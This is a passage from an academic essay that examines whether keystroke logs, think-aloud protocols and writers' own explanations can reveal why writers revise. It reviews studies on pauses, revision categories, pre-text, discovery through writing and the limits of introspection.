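The pauses between words are the most useful detail for judging the second premise. Students paused between words both when copying and when drafting. Deane and colleagues attribute the pauses in copying to looking at the article, and those in drafting to finding ideas and putting them into words. That is surely right, but the researchers could tell the two apart because they had set the tasks. Someone who saw only a two-second gap between "the" and "school" would not know whether the student was looking at the article or trying to think of a word.

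A program that compared only average typing speed could miss the difference between copying and composing. Adults' average time between keystrokes stays about the same whether they copy a fable, write an email or summarise a journal article, but the amount they delete changes. The time between words distinguishes copying from summarising the article, but not from writing the email.

Detecting copied text relies on these contrasts. Suppose a student has an AI system write an essay and then retypes it into an editor that blocks pasting. The final text might look like an ordinary essay, but the log should resemble Deane and colleagues' copying sessions, with few long stops before sentences and hardly any changes away from the cursor. A typical drafting session would contain false starts and returns to earlier phrases. Programming teachers can already look for signs of plagiarism in charts, described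 by Zhou and colleagues, that follow the cursor through a program as someone writes it.

A large difference between groups of sessions doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on one student. A student who typed up their own handwritten essay would produce much the same log as one who retyped an essay from a chatbot. Another student might reword an AI-written paragraph sentence by sentence, making corrections along the way, which could look a lot like drafting. The log can be good evidence that someone was transcribing, but a teacher needs other evidence to establish who wrote the text.

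Even a perfect detector would identify only where the text came from. It could show that the student composed the museum essay at the keyboard, but not whether they had abandoned an argument about principle or just misspelled a word.

### Where drafting gives way to revision

Most sessions contain more than one activity, so separating them means finding where each one starts and ends. The boundary between first draft and final revision should be one of the easier ones to find, because many writers finish a draft and then return to the top.

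In *Phase to Phase*, Conijn, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tried to detect automatically where one writing phase ends and the next begins. They used keystroke data from 80 people writing from sources in their first language and 88 people simplifying texts in a second language. Human annotators marked the phases. Software then searched for change points, which are moments when the statistical behaviour of a measurement shifts. For example, the cursor may stop moving steadily forward and start to jump around.

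The researchers gave the software five kinds of information to detect when a writer changed phase. The most useful were how much of the final text the writer had produced so far, the difference between the number of characters typed and the number still in the text, and the cursor's position. Visits to sources and the timing of pauses helped less.

The software found plenty of change points but often failed to identify the one that marked the start of revision. Its choice was within 60 seconds of the human annotation in 49% of cases, including the 31% where it matched exactly. Conijn and colleagues call this accuracy mediocre.

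Part of the trouble may lie in the idea of a final revision phase. Suppose a writer is halfway through the last paragraph, goes back and spends five minutes repairing the introduction, then returns to add a closing sentence. By Baaijen's rule, final revision began when the writer went back, and the closing sentence doesn't count as drafting. Conijn and colleagues also cite a rule by Xu, which excludes changes from the final revision phase if the writer later adds more text at the end. By that rule, the five minutes on the introduction were still part of the drafting. The same keystrokes are classified differently because the two rules define final revision differently, not because either researcher misread the log.

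Other researchers avoid the problem by dividing time mechanically. Conijn and colleagues found that the most common method of this kind splits each session into three equal parts. Another study used five parts, with the first as a stand-in for planning and the last for revision. Dividing time this way makes sessions easy to compare, but it would label some of the session as planning and some as revision even if the person typed from the first second to the last.

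### Labels for single edits

A person who reads the words can use much more information than an algorithm that follows the cursor. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded ten computer science graduate students working on five research papers over four months and labelled 61,504 edits with the writer's intention, choosing from 15 categories such as generating ideas, producing text, improving clarity and correcting scientific details.

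Two annotators developed the categories with help from a cognitive linguist, and reached an agreement score of 0.71 on a sample of 1,000 keystrokes. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to common labels. Producing text accounts for 57% of the edits in the collection, so agreement on the rarer and more interesting intentions may well be lower. Agreement also shows only that the annotators interpreted an edit in the same way, and both could be wrong about what the writer intended.

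Some of the examples could easily be read differently. One edit, labeled linguistic style, replaced "believe" with "posit". That label is plausible, but the writer may have become less sure of the claim and wanted a verb that committed them to less. Another edit, labeled scientific accuracy, replaced one correlation coefficient with another (the two values were 0.78 and 0.68). The writer may have rerun an analysis or mistyped a digit.

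The labelling scheme also assigns each edit one primary intention. That makes the data easier to analyse, but it builds the second premise into the data, because an edit that improved the style and softened the claim would still get one label. Le and colleagues found that more than half of the writing sessions mixed three or more intentions, so the writers often pursued several aims close together.

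A more cautious approach is to match log events to units of language without inferring the writer's intentions. Vasylets and Marín (2025), in *Linguistic and Behavioral Alignment in Writing*, searched for studies published between 2000 and 2023 that connected pauses, bursts or revisions with units such as words, phrases and clauses. Only nine studies met their criteria. They found some meaningful links, but the studies were too varied to support a definitive conclusion.

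Researchers define revision differently. Vasylets and Marín mention one study that counted presses of backspace and delete but ignored insertions, and another that counted insertions too. Under the narrower definition, a writer who inserts "not" into a finished sentence hasn't revised it. Even if researchers agreed on definitions and found firm links, those links would show where in a sentence people tend to stop or make changes. This would narrow the possible reasons for a particular change without identifying the actual one.

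### Automatic process labels

Zhou and colleagues' editor, IRIS, uses rules about pauses, typing and deletions to label planning, translating and reviewing. The rules depend on one process dominating each stretch of the log, and the ten remarks in a single pause are a problem for that assumption. They also depend on each process happening at the same time as the typing or pausing that represents it, which is doubtful when writers plan while typing.

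The labels matter more because IRIS passes the labelled history to a language model, so that the writer can ask questions about it in ordinary English. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is "What part of the writing was I stuck on the longest?" The log doesn't record when a writer is stuck, so the model has to infer it from something else, such as a long pause or repeated changes to one passage. If the writer took a break before the third paragraph, the model might wrongly identify that paragraph as the hardest.

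IRIS links its answers to saved states of the text, so the writer can check that a passage changed, but the link doesn't show whether the writer was struggling with it. IRIS also highlights heavily edited passages in a darker shade. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a dark passage might mean the writer struggled over word choice and an unmarked one that the writer paid it little attention, but a passage can also be unmarked because the writer got it right the first time.

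These weaknesses did limited harm in Zhou and colleagues' studies because the people reading the labels had done the writing. They compared the software's account with their own beliefs about how they work, and sometimes rejected it. A teacher or employer couldn't make that comparison, and would probably take "planning" as an observation when it is a guess.

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 logs of people revising abstracts of computer science papers. The papers' human authors had written some of the abstracts and AI had written the others, and some editors knew which kind they had. The researchers divided the logs into 3,941 bursts of editing, used an algorithm to group similar bursts, and named the groups after what the editors visibly did. The four main families were expansion (28% of bursts),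 pruning (23%), substitution (30%) and restructuring (19%).

A label like "substitution" is informative, and anyone can check it against the text. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew that an abstract came from AI did less restructuring, by about 16 percentage points, and more substitution, by about 19 points. Those who knew that a person had written the abstract did more restructuring and less substitution. Because the experiment assigned editors to these conditions at random, these differences are good evidence that knowing the source changed how they edited.

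Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues attribute the change to a stigma against AI text. That is possible, but the editors may also have assumed that an AI abstract would be competently organised and need only better wording. Or they may have thought that a text nobody had worked hard on wasn't worth reorganising. The behavioural labels fit all three explanations, so an obvious next step would be to ask the editors.

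### What is normal for a particular writer

A log is also easier to interpret if we know how the person usually writes. Suppose the museum essay contains 200 deletions. Something about this essay may have been difficult if the student normally makes 50, but the deletions are probably just a habit if the student always makes about 200.

In *Writing Traits*, Dux Speltz, Roeser and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such habits are. Thirty American university students each wrote three argumentative essays, at least a week apart, on animal rights, green technology and the purpose of science. The researchers took 17 measures from keystrokes and eye movements and reduced them to four dimensions: pausing, revising, looking back at the text, and writing in order. They then sorted the 90 sessions into three clusters of similar behaviour.

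Sixteen of the 30 students stayed in the same cluster for all three essays. If sessions had fallen at random into three equally large clusters, only about three students would have done so. The other 14 switched once, and their behaviour tended to be close already to the cluster they moved to. So writers seem to carry habits from one essay to the next, at least when the essays are of the same kind.

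The earlier results that Dux Speltz and colleagues review are more mixed. When 48 students filled in questionnaires about their coursework, 81% reported one pattern of writing more often than any other. But people may describe what they believe they usually do, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Van Steendam and others logged 658 Dutch secondary school students on four tasks, and only 21% showed the same pattern on all four, with another 26% showing it on three. Those tasks mixed informative and argumentative writing, and the patterns mostly concerned the use of sources, so the lower figure doesn't directly contradict the newer one.

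Equipment can affect a writer's profile even more than the task does. Van Waes and Schellens found that 11 of 20 writers kept the same profile when the number of lines visible on the screen changed. When they had people write once by keyboard and once with pen and paper, all but two changed profile.

A useful baseline therefore has to come from similar tasks, preferably several, done on similar equipment. Even then, a departure from it shows only that the writer behaved unusually. A student who deletes four times as much as usual may be rethinking the argument or typing on a borrowed laptop with a sticky keyboard.

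## Revisions that leave no mark, and ideas formed by writing

Even an accurately labelled log covers only what the writer typed. This is a problem for the third premise, that writers write down the changes that matter and that each written change is a change of mind.

### What a visible change amounts to

In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed sorting revisions by their effect on the text. As Guislain explains in *Revision* (1988), a review of the early research, they separated surface changes, which neither add information nor remove it, from changes of meaning, which do. A surface change may be formal, such as a corrected spelling, or it may be a paraphrase. A change of meaning is minor if a summary of the text would stay the same, and major if the summary would have to change. Here are invented examples from the student's essay on museum charges:

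| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, formal | Charges effect families. | Charges affect families. |
| Surface, paraphrase | Museums ought to be free. | Museums should be free. |
| Meaning, minor | Visits fell after the charge. | Visits fell by a fifth after the charge. |
| Meaning, major | Museums should be free. | Museums should charge tourists. |

Anyone can apply the summary test to two versions of a text without knowing the writer, which makes the scheme practical but also means that it classifies texts rather than thoughts. When the journalist replaced "ignored" with "overlooked", the meaning changed. But another journalist might make the same replacement just to avoid repeating "ignored" from the previous sentence, thinking the two words were synonyms. Readers would then get a different claim about the council, although the writer hadn't changed their mind about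 it.

Students seem to make many changes in that spirit. *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays, rewrote each one twice, and discussed the changes in interviews. Sommers sorted the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme).

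The students mostly swapped words. They worried about repetition, looked for more impressive vocabulary, and stopped revising once the draft broke no rules they knew of. Sommers concluded that they treated the meaning as finished and thought only the wording needed improvement. They changed their ideas only in the introduction, where some tried two or three versions.

The experienced writers made changes at every level, most often by adding or deleting sentences, and said that they were looking for the shape of their argument. One had learned to "keep writing a first draft until I figure out what I want to say". Their larger changes didn't always reflect a change of mind. A writer working on an essay about the energy crisis replaced public examples with private ones, because private examples would be less controversial and so more persuasive. By Faigley and Witte's test that is a change of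 meaning, because the writer had replaced some information with other information, but the writer's opinion about energy may not have changed.

When Sommers asked students why they hadn't changed more, they typically answered that they "knew something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. Their drafts contained no sign of that judgment.

Sommers doesn't report how often these patterns occur, and much of what she says about the writers' aims comes from the writers themselves. Guislain adds that Sommers didn't have anyone rate the essays, so the study can't show that the experienced writers' revisions produced better texts. The study is still good evidence that people use the same few operations for very different purposes.

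### What newer tagging schemes add

Drafts on paper show what changed between versions, but not when or in what order. Newer schemes use logs to add the timing and order. *A Product- and Process-Oriented Tagset for Revisions in Writing* describes each revision by nine properties: its trigger, orientation, evaluation, action, linguistic domain, place in the text, place in time, duration and sequence.

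A log shows where and when a revision happened and how long it took, without any interpretation. It also shows the order of revisions, once researchers agree on where one ends and the next begins. The journalist's move from "ignored" through "missed" to "overlooked", for example, could count as one revision or two. Software can usually identify from the characters whether the writer deleted, inserted or replaced something, and whether it was a letter, a word or a sentence.

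Orientation is harder because it includes Faigley and Witte's question of whether a change affects the surface or the meaning, and somebody has to read the words to decide. The trigger is harder still. An eye tracker may show that a writer looked back at "ignored" just before deleting it. That is a good reason to think that seeing the word prompted the change, but it doesn't show what the writer disliked about the word.

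The schemes still need a lot of human labour. For *A Process-oriented Dataset of Revisions during Writing*, Conijn, Dux Speltz and colleagues recorded keystrokes and eye movements from 65 students and identified 7,120 revisions, about 110 per student. Software extracted 31 features of each revision, and people annotated another 18 by hand.

Researchers can only describe revisions that reached the screen, however many features they add. *Automated extraction of revision events from keystroke data* defines revision broadly enough to include changes in the writer's mind before any text appears. It calls these internal revisions and leaves them out because keystroke data do not show them.

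### Sentences revised before anyone types them

These internal revisions work on what Witte later called pre-text, which is wording that a writer forms mentally before writing it down. Pre-text is more specific than a plan. "Say something about cost" is a plan, while "the main objection is cost" is pre-text, because it already has words in an order and the writer can find fault with them.

Witte looked for pre-text in think-aloud protocols from first-year college students. This method works well because people often say a phrase before they write it, and may say two or three versions. In the transcript that Baaijen turned into a hypothetical log, the writer who tried three continuations aloud during a single pause was revising pre-text. Speaking aloud may encourage people to put more into words than they would in silence, so the protocols are better evidence that pre-text exists than of how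 much of it an ordinary writer produces.

The abstract of Witte's article in *College Composition and Communication* (Vol. 38, No. 4, December 1987) lists four observations about pre-text. Pre-text directly affects the direction of the written text. Writers can store it in memory and use it in the text. They revise it with the same strategies they use on written text. It is a necessary link between having an idea and writing it down, rather than a fixed stage of composing.

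The claim about shared strategies matters most for reading a log. If writers delete, replace and reorder mental sentences just as they do typed ones, the same piece of work can leave a long record or none. Here are two invented logs, in which "×22" means that the writer pressed backspace 22 times:

```
Student A:  Charging·is·unfair.{1900}[BACK]·to·families.{2600}[BACK ×22]keeps·families·away.

Student B:  {4500}Charging·keeps·families·away.
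```

Both students end with "Charging keeps families away." Student A first wrote that charging was unfair, then that it was unfair to families, then dropped fairness and made a claim about attendance. Student B went through the same three versions mentally and typed only the last. Student A's log contains two revisions, at least one of which changed the meaning, and Student B's contains a pause. A third student who thought of the sentence at once, but spent four and a half seconds looking for a pen before typing it, would leave the same log as Student B.

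Student B might also have worked out the sentence a paragraph earlier and remembered it, in which case there might be no long pause near it. People probably don't write most of their sentences this way, since they seemed to plan so little ahead in the picture-description experiments. But a writer is more likely to do it for an important sentence, such as a thesis or an opening line, and a reader of the log would most want those sentences explained.

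In a 1985 essay that Guislain quotes, Witte argued that a writer who settles a problem in the pre-text may have little or nothing to rewrite, while a problem that survives into the written text is likely to cause a revision there, if the writer knows how to fix it. If he is right, a log is a biased sample of a writer's changes as well as an incomplete one, because it contains mainly the problems that the writer didn't catch while editing mentally. Someone who is good at spotting weak arguments but bad at spelling would leave a log full of spelling corrections, and a reader might take this person for a superficial thinker.

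Writers who visibly revise more are not always more skilled, and their essays are not always better. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults, and found that the experts revised less than the advanced students. Lillian Bridwell, whose 1980 study Guislain also reviews, had 100 final-year school students write an essay in one class period and revise it in another. The second drafts were better on average, but one of the least revised essays received high ratings, and the most heavily revised essays ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

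Neither study shows that the people who revised little on the page had revised a lot mentally. The experts may have found the task easy, and Faigley and Witte thought that familiarity with a subject and an audience affects how much people revise. Six people is also a very small group, and Bridwell's essay is a single example. These results do rule out using the number of visible changes as a measure of how much thought went into a text. A log with no revisions could result from heavy mental revision, an easy sentence, or copying.

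### When there was no earlier thought to record

Pre-text suggests that the real reasoning came before the record. In David Galbraith's dual-process account of writing, by contrast, putting an idea into words can create the idea, so a reader who looks for the reasoning behind a sentence may be looking for something that didn't exist until the writer wrote the sentence.

Baaijen and Galbraith (2018), in *Discovery Through Writing*, explain how this could work. They draw on connectionist models of memory and reject the view that a writer retrieves a finished idea from memory and translates it into language. In connectionist models, knowledge consists of the strengths of connections among a very large number of simple units. A prompt activates many units at once, and activation passes along the connections until it settles into a stable pattern. That pattern is the content the writer puts into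 words.

The result only partly matches what the writer knows. The words the writer has just produced become part of the prompt for the next round, which adds to the idea or corrects it, so the idea takes shape over several bursts of writing. Galbraith calls this knowledge-constituting. A student might type "Charging keeps families away, which matters because" with no idea of what comes next. The student might then write that museums are one of the few indoor places where nobody has to buy anything, and realise that the essay is about public space.

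The account includes a second process, deliberate planning, in which writers evaluate and rearrange ideas they already have to suit a purpose and an audience. Planning makes ideas more coherent, but Galbraith holds that it creates no new content by itself. *The Work of Writing* (Galbraith and Baaijen, 2018) describes a basic conflict between the two processes, because writers rarely come to understand something in the order that suits a reader.

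The rival view comes from Flower and Hayes, and from Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia. They also believed that skilled writers discover things by writing, but they attributed the discovery to solving problems of communication. A writer who asks how to convince a sceptical reader has to rethink the argument, and so comes to understand it better. If they are right, the work that improves a text should also improve the writer's understanding, which researchers had mostly assumed without testing.

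### Testing discovery with a log

Baaijen and Galbraith tested the two accounts on Dutch university students, using the same writing task as Baaijen's thesis, a newspaper article about computers. They recruited 84 students and analysed data from 78. Everyone spent ten minutes listing ideas, and the researchers then took the lists away. For the next five minutes, the researchers randomly assigned students to write either a structured outline or one sentence summing up their opinion. Everyone then wrote the article while Inputlog ran.

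Just before and just after writing, the students rated how much they felt they knew about the topic, from 1 (very little) to 7 (a great deal). The change in this rating was the measure of discovery, and the analysis adjusted for each student's first rating. Two experienced writing tutors rated the articles on a nine-point scale, and their ratings agreed closely (correlation 0.84).

Baaijen and Galbraith calculated two combined measures from the logs. The first was how far writers produced the text in order, without jumping back to insert, reread or rearrange. The second placed sentence production on a scale from controlled to spontaneous. Controlled writers paused longer between sentences and changed less of what they had just typed than spontaneous writers did. Both accounts predicted that writers who reorganised their text would gain more understanding. But the problem-solving account predicted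 larger gains for controlled writers, while the dual-process account predicted larger gains for spontaneous writers who weren't following an outline.

Students who reorganised more did report larger gains, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.24 between writing in order and gaining understanding). The results for sentence production depended on the kind of plan:

| Plan | Gain in understanding | Quality of the text |
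|---|---|---|
| One-sentence opinion | Larger when sentences were spontaneous | Higher when sentences were controlled, but only if the writer also reorganised the text |
| Outline | Generally small, and smaller when sentences were spontaneous | No clear link with either measure |

Among students without an outline, then, the style of sentence production associated with discovery was the opposite of the style associated with good writing. Across all the students, gains in understanding did not correlate significantly with text quality. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single process produces both, and Baaijen and Galbraith reasonably treat it as evidence for the dual-process account.

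The reversal between the two rows is probably the most important result for anyone reading a log. Brief pauses and frequent changes within sentences were associated with growing understanding in students who had written down only an opinion, but with understanding that shrank or stayed the same in students who had an outline. The students made their plans before the logged session began, so someone who had only the keystrokes would see the same halting sentences in both groups and could not tell which relationship applied.

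The evidence for discovery through writing has some gaps. The researchers assigned the plans at random but not the way students wrote their sentences, so spontaneous writing may not have caused the gains. A new idea from any source would also make a writer stop mid-sentence and change the words. Every student wrote an article, so the study can't show how much they would have gained by thinking about computers for half an hour without writing. A single rating of how much people feel they know is also a weak measure of understanding. In earlier studies, such ratings correlated at about 0.70 with the number of new ideas people produced after writing, but only under certain conditions.

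Carol Berkenkotter's in-depth study of Donald Murray, a well-known writer and teacher of writing, provides at least one case on the other side. According to Guislain, Murray made his most substantial changes when he was thinking about his audience, as the problem-solving account would predict. This is evidence from only one writer, but he had good reason to expect the opposite, because he believed that writers first revise to discover what they have to say and only later revise for readers.

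### Incomplete record or part of the thinking

The two ideas lead to opposite readings of a deleted phrase. If a writer normally edits pre-text, they have already checked a phrase to some extent before it reaches the screen. Deleting it means they have found a fault they missed, which is fairly close to changing their mind. If the writer is forming the idea by writing, the phrase was a first attempt to find out what they thought, and deleting it doesn't reverse a decision because they hadn't made one. The creative writer who used IRIS described small edits in much the same way, as trying out words.

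Pre-text and knowledge-constituting also leave different gaps in the log. With pre-text, some of the reasoning happened earlier, in words, and a transcript of the writer's inner speech would supply it. With knowledge-constituting, the typed phrases are steps in the reasoning, so the log contains more of the reasoning than a reader might expect, though not all of it. In Galbraith's account, a pattern of activation that the writer can't observe produces each phrase, so even a complete set of phrases would not explain why one led to the next.

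Most texts surely involve both processes. A student might discover a point halfway through a paragraph, then carefully compose the next sentence in their head because the point now seems worth stating well. So it makes more sense to ask which process produced a particular sentence than which one a particular writer uses.

The log provides only weak evidence. A long pause followed by a clean sentence may reflect pre-text, and a halting sentence may reflect an idea still forming, but an outline, a habit or a bad keyboard could produce either pattern. Better evidence has to come from outside the log, and most of it requires preparation.

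One way to tell whether an idea was formed by writing is to find out what the writer thought beforehand. If a student in Baaijen and Galbraith's study had listed "computers make people lonely" and then argued it in the article, the idea would have predated the article. An idea's absence from the list is weaker evidence that it formed during writing, since ten minutes isn't enough to list everything one believes.

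Another method is to interrupt the writer. In earlier research by Ronald Kellogg, a tone sounded at intervals and writers reported which process they were engaged in. A researcher could adapt this by stopping writers at the start of a sentence and immediately asking for the rest of it. Writers with a stored pre-text should be able to recite it, while those still forming the idea should hesitate or give an answer that differs from what they then write. But the request might prompt people to compose a sentence on the spot, so the speed of the answer would matter as much as its content.

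Baaijen and Galbraith suggest using think-aloud protocols to examine the changes people make within sentences, though they expect these to be less useful for studying the pauses before sentences. They propose measuring brain activity to study those pauses. Retrieving a ready-made idea should depend more on the hippocampus, which stores memories of particular episodes, and forming a new one should depend more on the neocortex, where general knowledge builds up gradually. These measurements could support the theory across many sentences and people, but they would be a poor way to determine how any one sentence came about.

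Having the same person compose a text again without writing anything down can't show whether an idea in it came from writing, because they remember the first attempt.

Once a text has been written, the only remaining evidence is whatever other traces survive. If the journalist had emailed a colleague an hour earlier to say that the council must have missed the warning, the view came before the sentence, and "ignored" was a slip or a loose choice of word. Without the email, the journalist may have reached that view only after seeing "ignored" on the screen and realizing it went too far.

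## Whether writers can say why they made a change

Few changes come with an explanation, so the obvious way to find out why the journalist changed "ignored" to "overlooked" is to ask. The fourth premise is that the reason a writer gives for a change is the reason they made it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people's explanations of their own behaviour deserve that much trust.

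### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people infer a plausible cause and report that, though it feels to them like introspection.

In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer raised the possibility, nearly everyone denied it.

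In another experiment, students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things of various kinds, such as a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

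Some of those reasons may have been true. If 10 students in 100 say "Tide" without the word pair and 20 say it with the pair, about half of the 20 would have said it anyway, perhaps because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right to name some other cause as more important. But the word pair presumably led the other half to say "Tide", and they gave the same sort of reason.

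The journalist could easily make the same mistake. A phrase like "an oversight by the clerk" in that morning's post might have helped bring "overlooked" to mind, and the journalist would probably still say the new word was fairer to the council.

People also say they were influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it increased the scene's impact.

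Nisbett and Bellows investigated where such explanations come from by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long job application in which five details varied, including whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment of an applicant.

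For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the real effects (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports matched the real effects poorly (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

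Whatever the right reading of that experiment, Nisbett and Wilson drew a useful standard from it. A report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a guess by someone who knows just the general situation. Anyone who reads the journalist's log could suggest that "ignored" was unfair, so it adds little when the journalist says so too. It would add much more if the journalist said that the council's clerk had phoned to explain that the warning went to the wrong office. (The same standard suits the reasons a language model gives, since it has learned from a great many human explanations.)

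### Reporting a thought and explaining it

The best-known reply is *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which argues that people can report what they are attending to because that information is in short-term memory. People make mistakes when asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer.

The model predicts that the effect of speaking on thinking depends on the instructions. People who say aloud words already in their heads should think as they would in silence, and people who have to put a mental image into words should think the same way but more slowly. People who have to explain each step may think differently, because explaining requires information they would otherwise have ignored.

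The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review are mostly consistent with this. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer.

Asking for reasons had a larger effect. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, and required some of them to state a reason for every move. This group solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others and did better on a harder puzzle afterwards. A follow-up experiment found a similar improvement when people gave their reasons silently, so the benefit came from producing reasons rather than from speaking. A researcher who interrupts a student to ask "Why did you delete that?" may therefore get a more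 considered essay than the student would have written alone.

Ericsson and Simon had three complaints about the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review. Many of the questions were easy to answer without consulting memory. Some required information that memory could not contain, such as why a person had behaved differently from people in another group. And the questions often came too late for the relevant thought to still be in short-term memory.

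The complaint about time is less convincing than the others, because Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers usually asked immediately, often within seconds. Still, a few seconds of other mental work can erase what is in short-term memory. The complaint about impossible questions seems right, because the people choosing stockings had no memory of what they would have picked if the row had been in a different order.

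Both sides discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had previously seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a useless hint, and all of them said it had helped.

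Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the real hint, while the people who left it out said the solution had come all at once. If the hint triggered the idea that quickly, it may never have stayed in short-term memory long enough for them to report it, which would explain the omission. The people who wrongly credited the twirled weight seem to have inferred that it helped. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts this kind of inference when a memory is missing, and Nisbett and Wilson also thought people were inferring.

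The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their plans, what they are attending to, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, but doubt that people can observe what connects one thought to the next.

This separates two similar statements a writer might make. "I thought 'ignored' was unfair, and then I deleted it" reports a thought and an action, and a writer who says so at the time is probably right. "I deleted it because it was unfair" adds that the thought caused the action, and the fourth premise depends on that added claim. The claim may also be true, but the journalist might have had the same thought about a dozen other words and kept them.

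### Thinking aloud while writing

In their think-aloud protocols, Hayes and Flower mostly wanted the first sort of statement, so their writers didn't have to defend each decision. Such a protocol can add a lot to a keystroke log. Galbraith and Vedder (2019), in *Methodological Advances in Investigating L2 Writing Processes*, discuss a student, writing in English as a second language, who ended a sentence with "as I have been an eager learner since my early childhood". A keystroke log combined with eye-tracking would show that the student typed "started", stopped, reread part of the sentence, tried "was" and stopped again. Only the protocol shows that the student was thinking about the word "learnt" during those pauses, which explains the episode as a search for a way to express an idea about learning.

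Protocols also contain evidence about the writer's goals. The researchers who recorded this student separated attempts to get around a gap in the writer's English from attempts to improve wording that was already adequate. The same deletion could serve either goal, and Galbraith and Vedder doubt that a reader could tell which from a log alone.

Marilyn Cooper and Michael Holzman objected in the 1980s that what people say while writing for a researcher is poor evidence of the cognitive processes behind their writing. Whether this objection holds depends partly on whether talking changes the writing, a problem known as reactivity. Xu and Ding credit Stratman and Hamp-Lyons with raising this concern in 1994 (*An Exploratory Study of Pauses in Computer-Assisted EFL Writing*, 2014). Janssen, van Waes and van den Bergh also examined it in *Effects of thinking aloud on writing processes* (1996).

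Most of the evidence that thinking aloud is harmless comes from puzzles and sorting tasks, which is a good reason to test writing separately. Sliding numbered tiles around leaves a person's verbal abilities largely free for talking, while a writer needs words for the essay and the commentary at the same time.

Experiments have found that thinking aloud has real but fairly small effects on writing. When 85 Chinese undergraduates wrote a story in English, some silently and some while thinking aloud, the two groups differed significantly on only two of 20 measures. Those who thought aloud used a less varied vocabulary and wrote less fluently. In another experiment, thinking aloud slowed writers down but did not reliably change how much they wrote or how complex their sentences were.

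These results suggest that the writing behind a protocol is usually fairly normal. They don't rule out subtler changes, such as a writer dropping a half-formed idea because it was too hard to say aloud. The loss of varied vocabulary is also a problem for studying word choice.

A bigger problem is that protocols are incomplete. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that people under heavy mental load tend to say less or stop talking, so a protocol is likely to omit the most when the writing is hardest. A protocol may capture pre-text that never reaches the page, and it is much better evidence that a writer had a thought than that they didn't. A writer who is silent before a difficult sentence may still have been thinking about it.

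### Explaining a replay

Researchers can question writers after a session instead of having them talk while they work. In stimulated recall, a writer watches a replay of their session and describes what they were thinking at each point. The replay is supposed to help the writer remember particular moments that a general question like "How did you revise?" would miss.

Révész, Michel and Lee (2019), in *Exploring Second Language Writers' Pausing and Revision Behaviors*, combined this method with keystroke logs and eye-tracking. Their 30 participants were Mandarin speakers with advanced English at a British university. Each had up to 40 minutes to write an essay on whether it is better to study abroad or stay at home.

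Twelve of them then watched a replay that showed both their typing and where they had been looking. They could stop it at any point to comment. The researcher also stopped it at pauses, revisions and unusual eye movements that they hadn't commented on. They were told to report only what they had been thinking at the time, which is close to what Ericsson and Simon would recommend. But the interviews took 60 to 90 minutes, so much of what the writers described had happened well over half an hour earlier.

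Here is what they talked about, as a share of their comments on each kind of event:

| Subject of the comment | Pauses between words (146 comments) | Pauses between sentences (63) | Revisions (315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning content or organisation | 34% | 40% | 14% |
| Putting ideas into language | 57% | 24% | 70% |
| Checking the text | 4% | 27% | No such category |
| Could not remember | 5% | 10% | 16% |

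Révész and colleagues conclude that pauses between sentences were more often about planning and pauses between words more often about language. Those were the most common topics in writers' comments on each kind of pause, but planning made up only a slightly larger share of the comments between sentences than between words. Writers differed more in how often they mentioned language, which they did much less between sentences, and checking what they had written, which they did much more. If these comments are accurate, a reader who labelled every pause before a sentence as planning would be wrong more often than right.

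Most revisions were about language too. By the study's counts, though, the share of comments about planning rose with the size of the change, from 4% for changes smaller than a word to 29% for changes to a whole sentence or more.

In about one in six comments on a revision, the writer could not say what they had been thinking, even with the change visible in the replay. This is mildly reassuring, because people who were simply inventing plausible reasons would seldom need to say they didn't know. It is also a direct problem for the fourth premise, which assumes there is a stated reason to evaluate.

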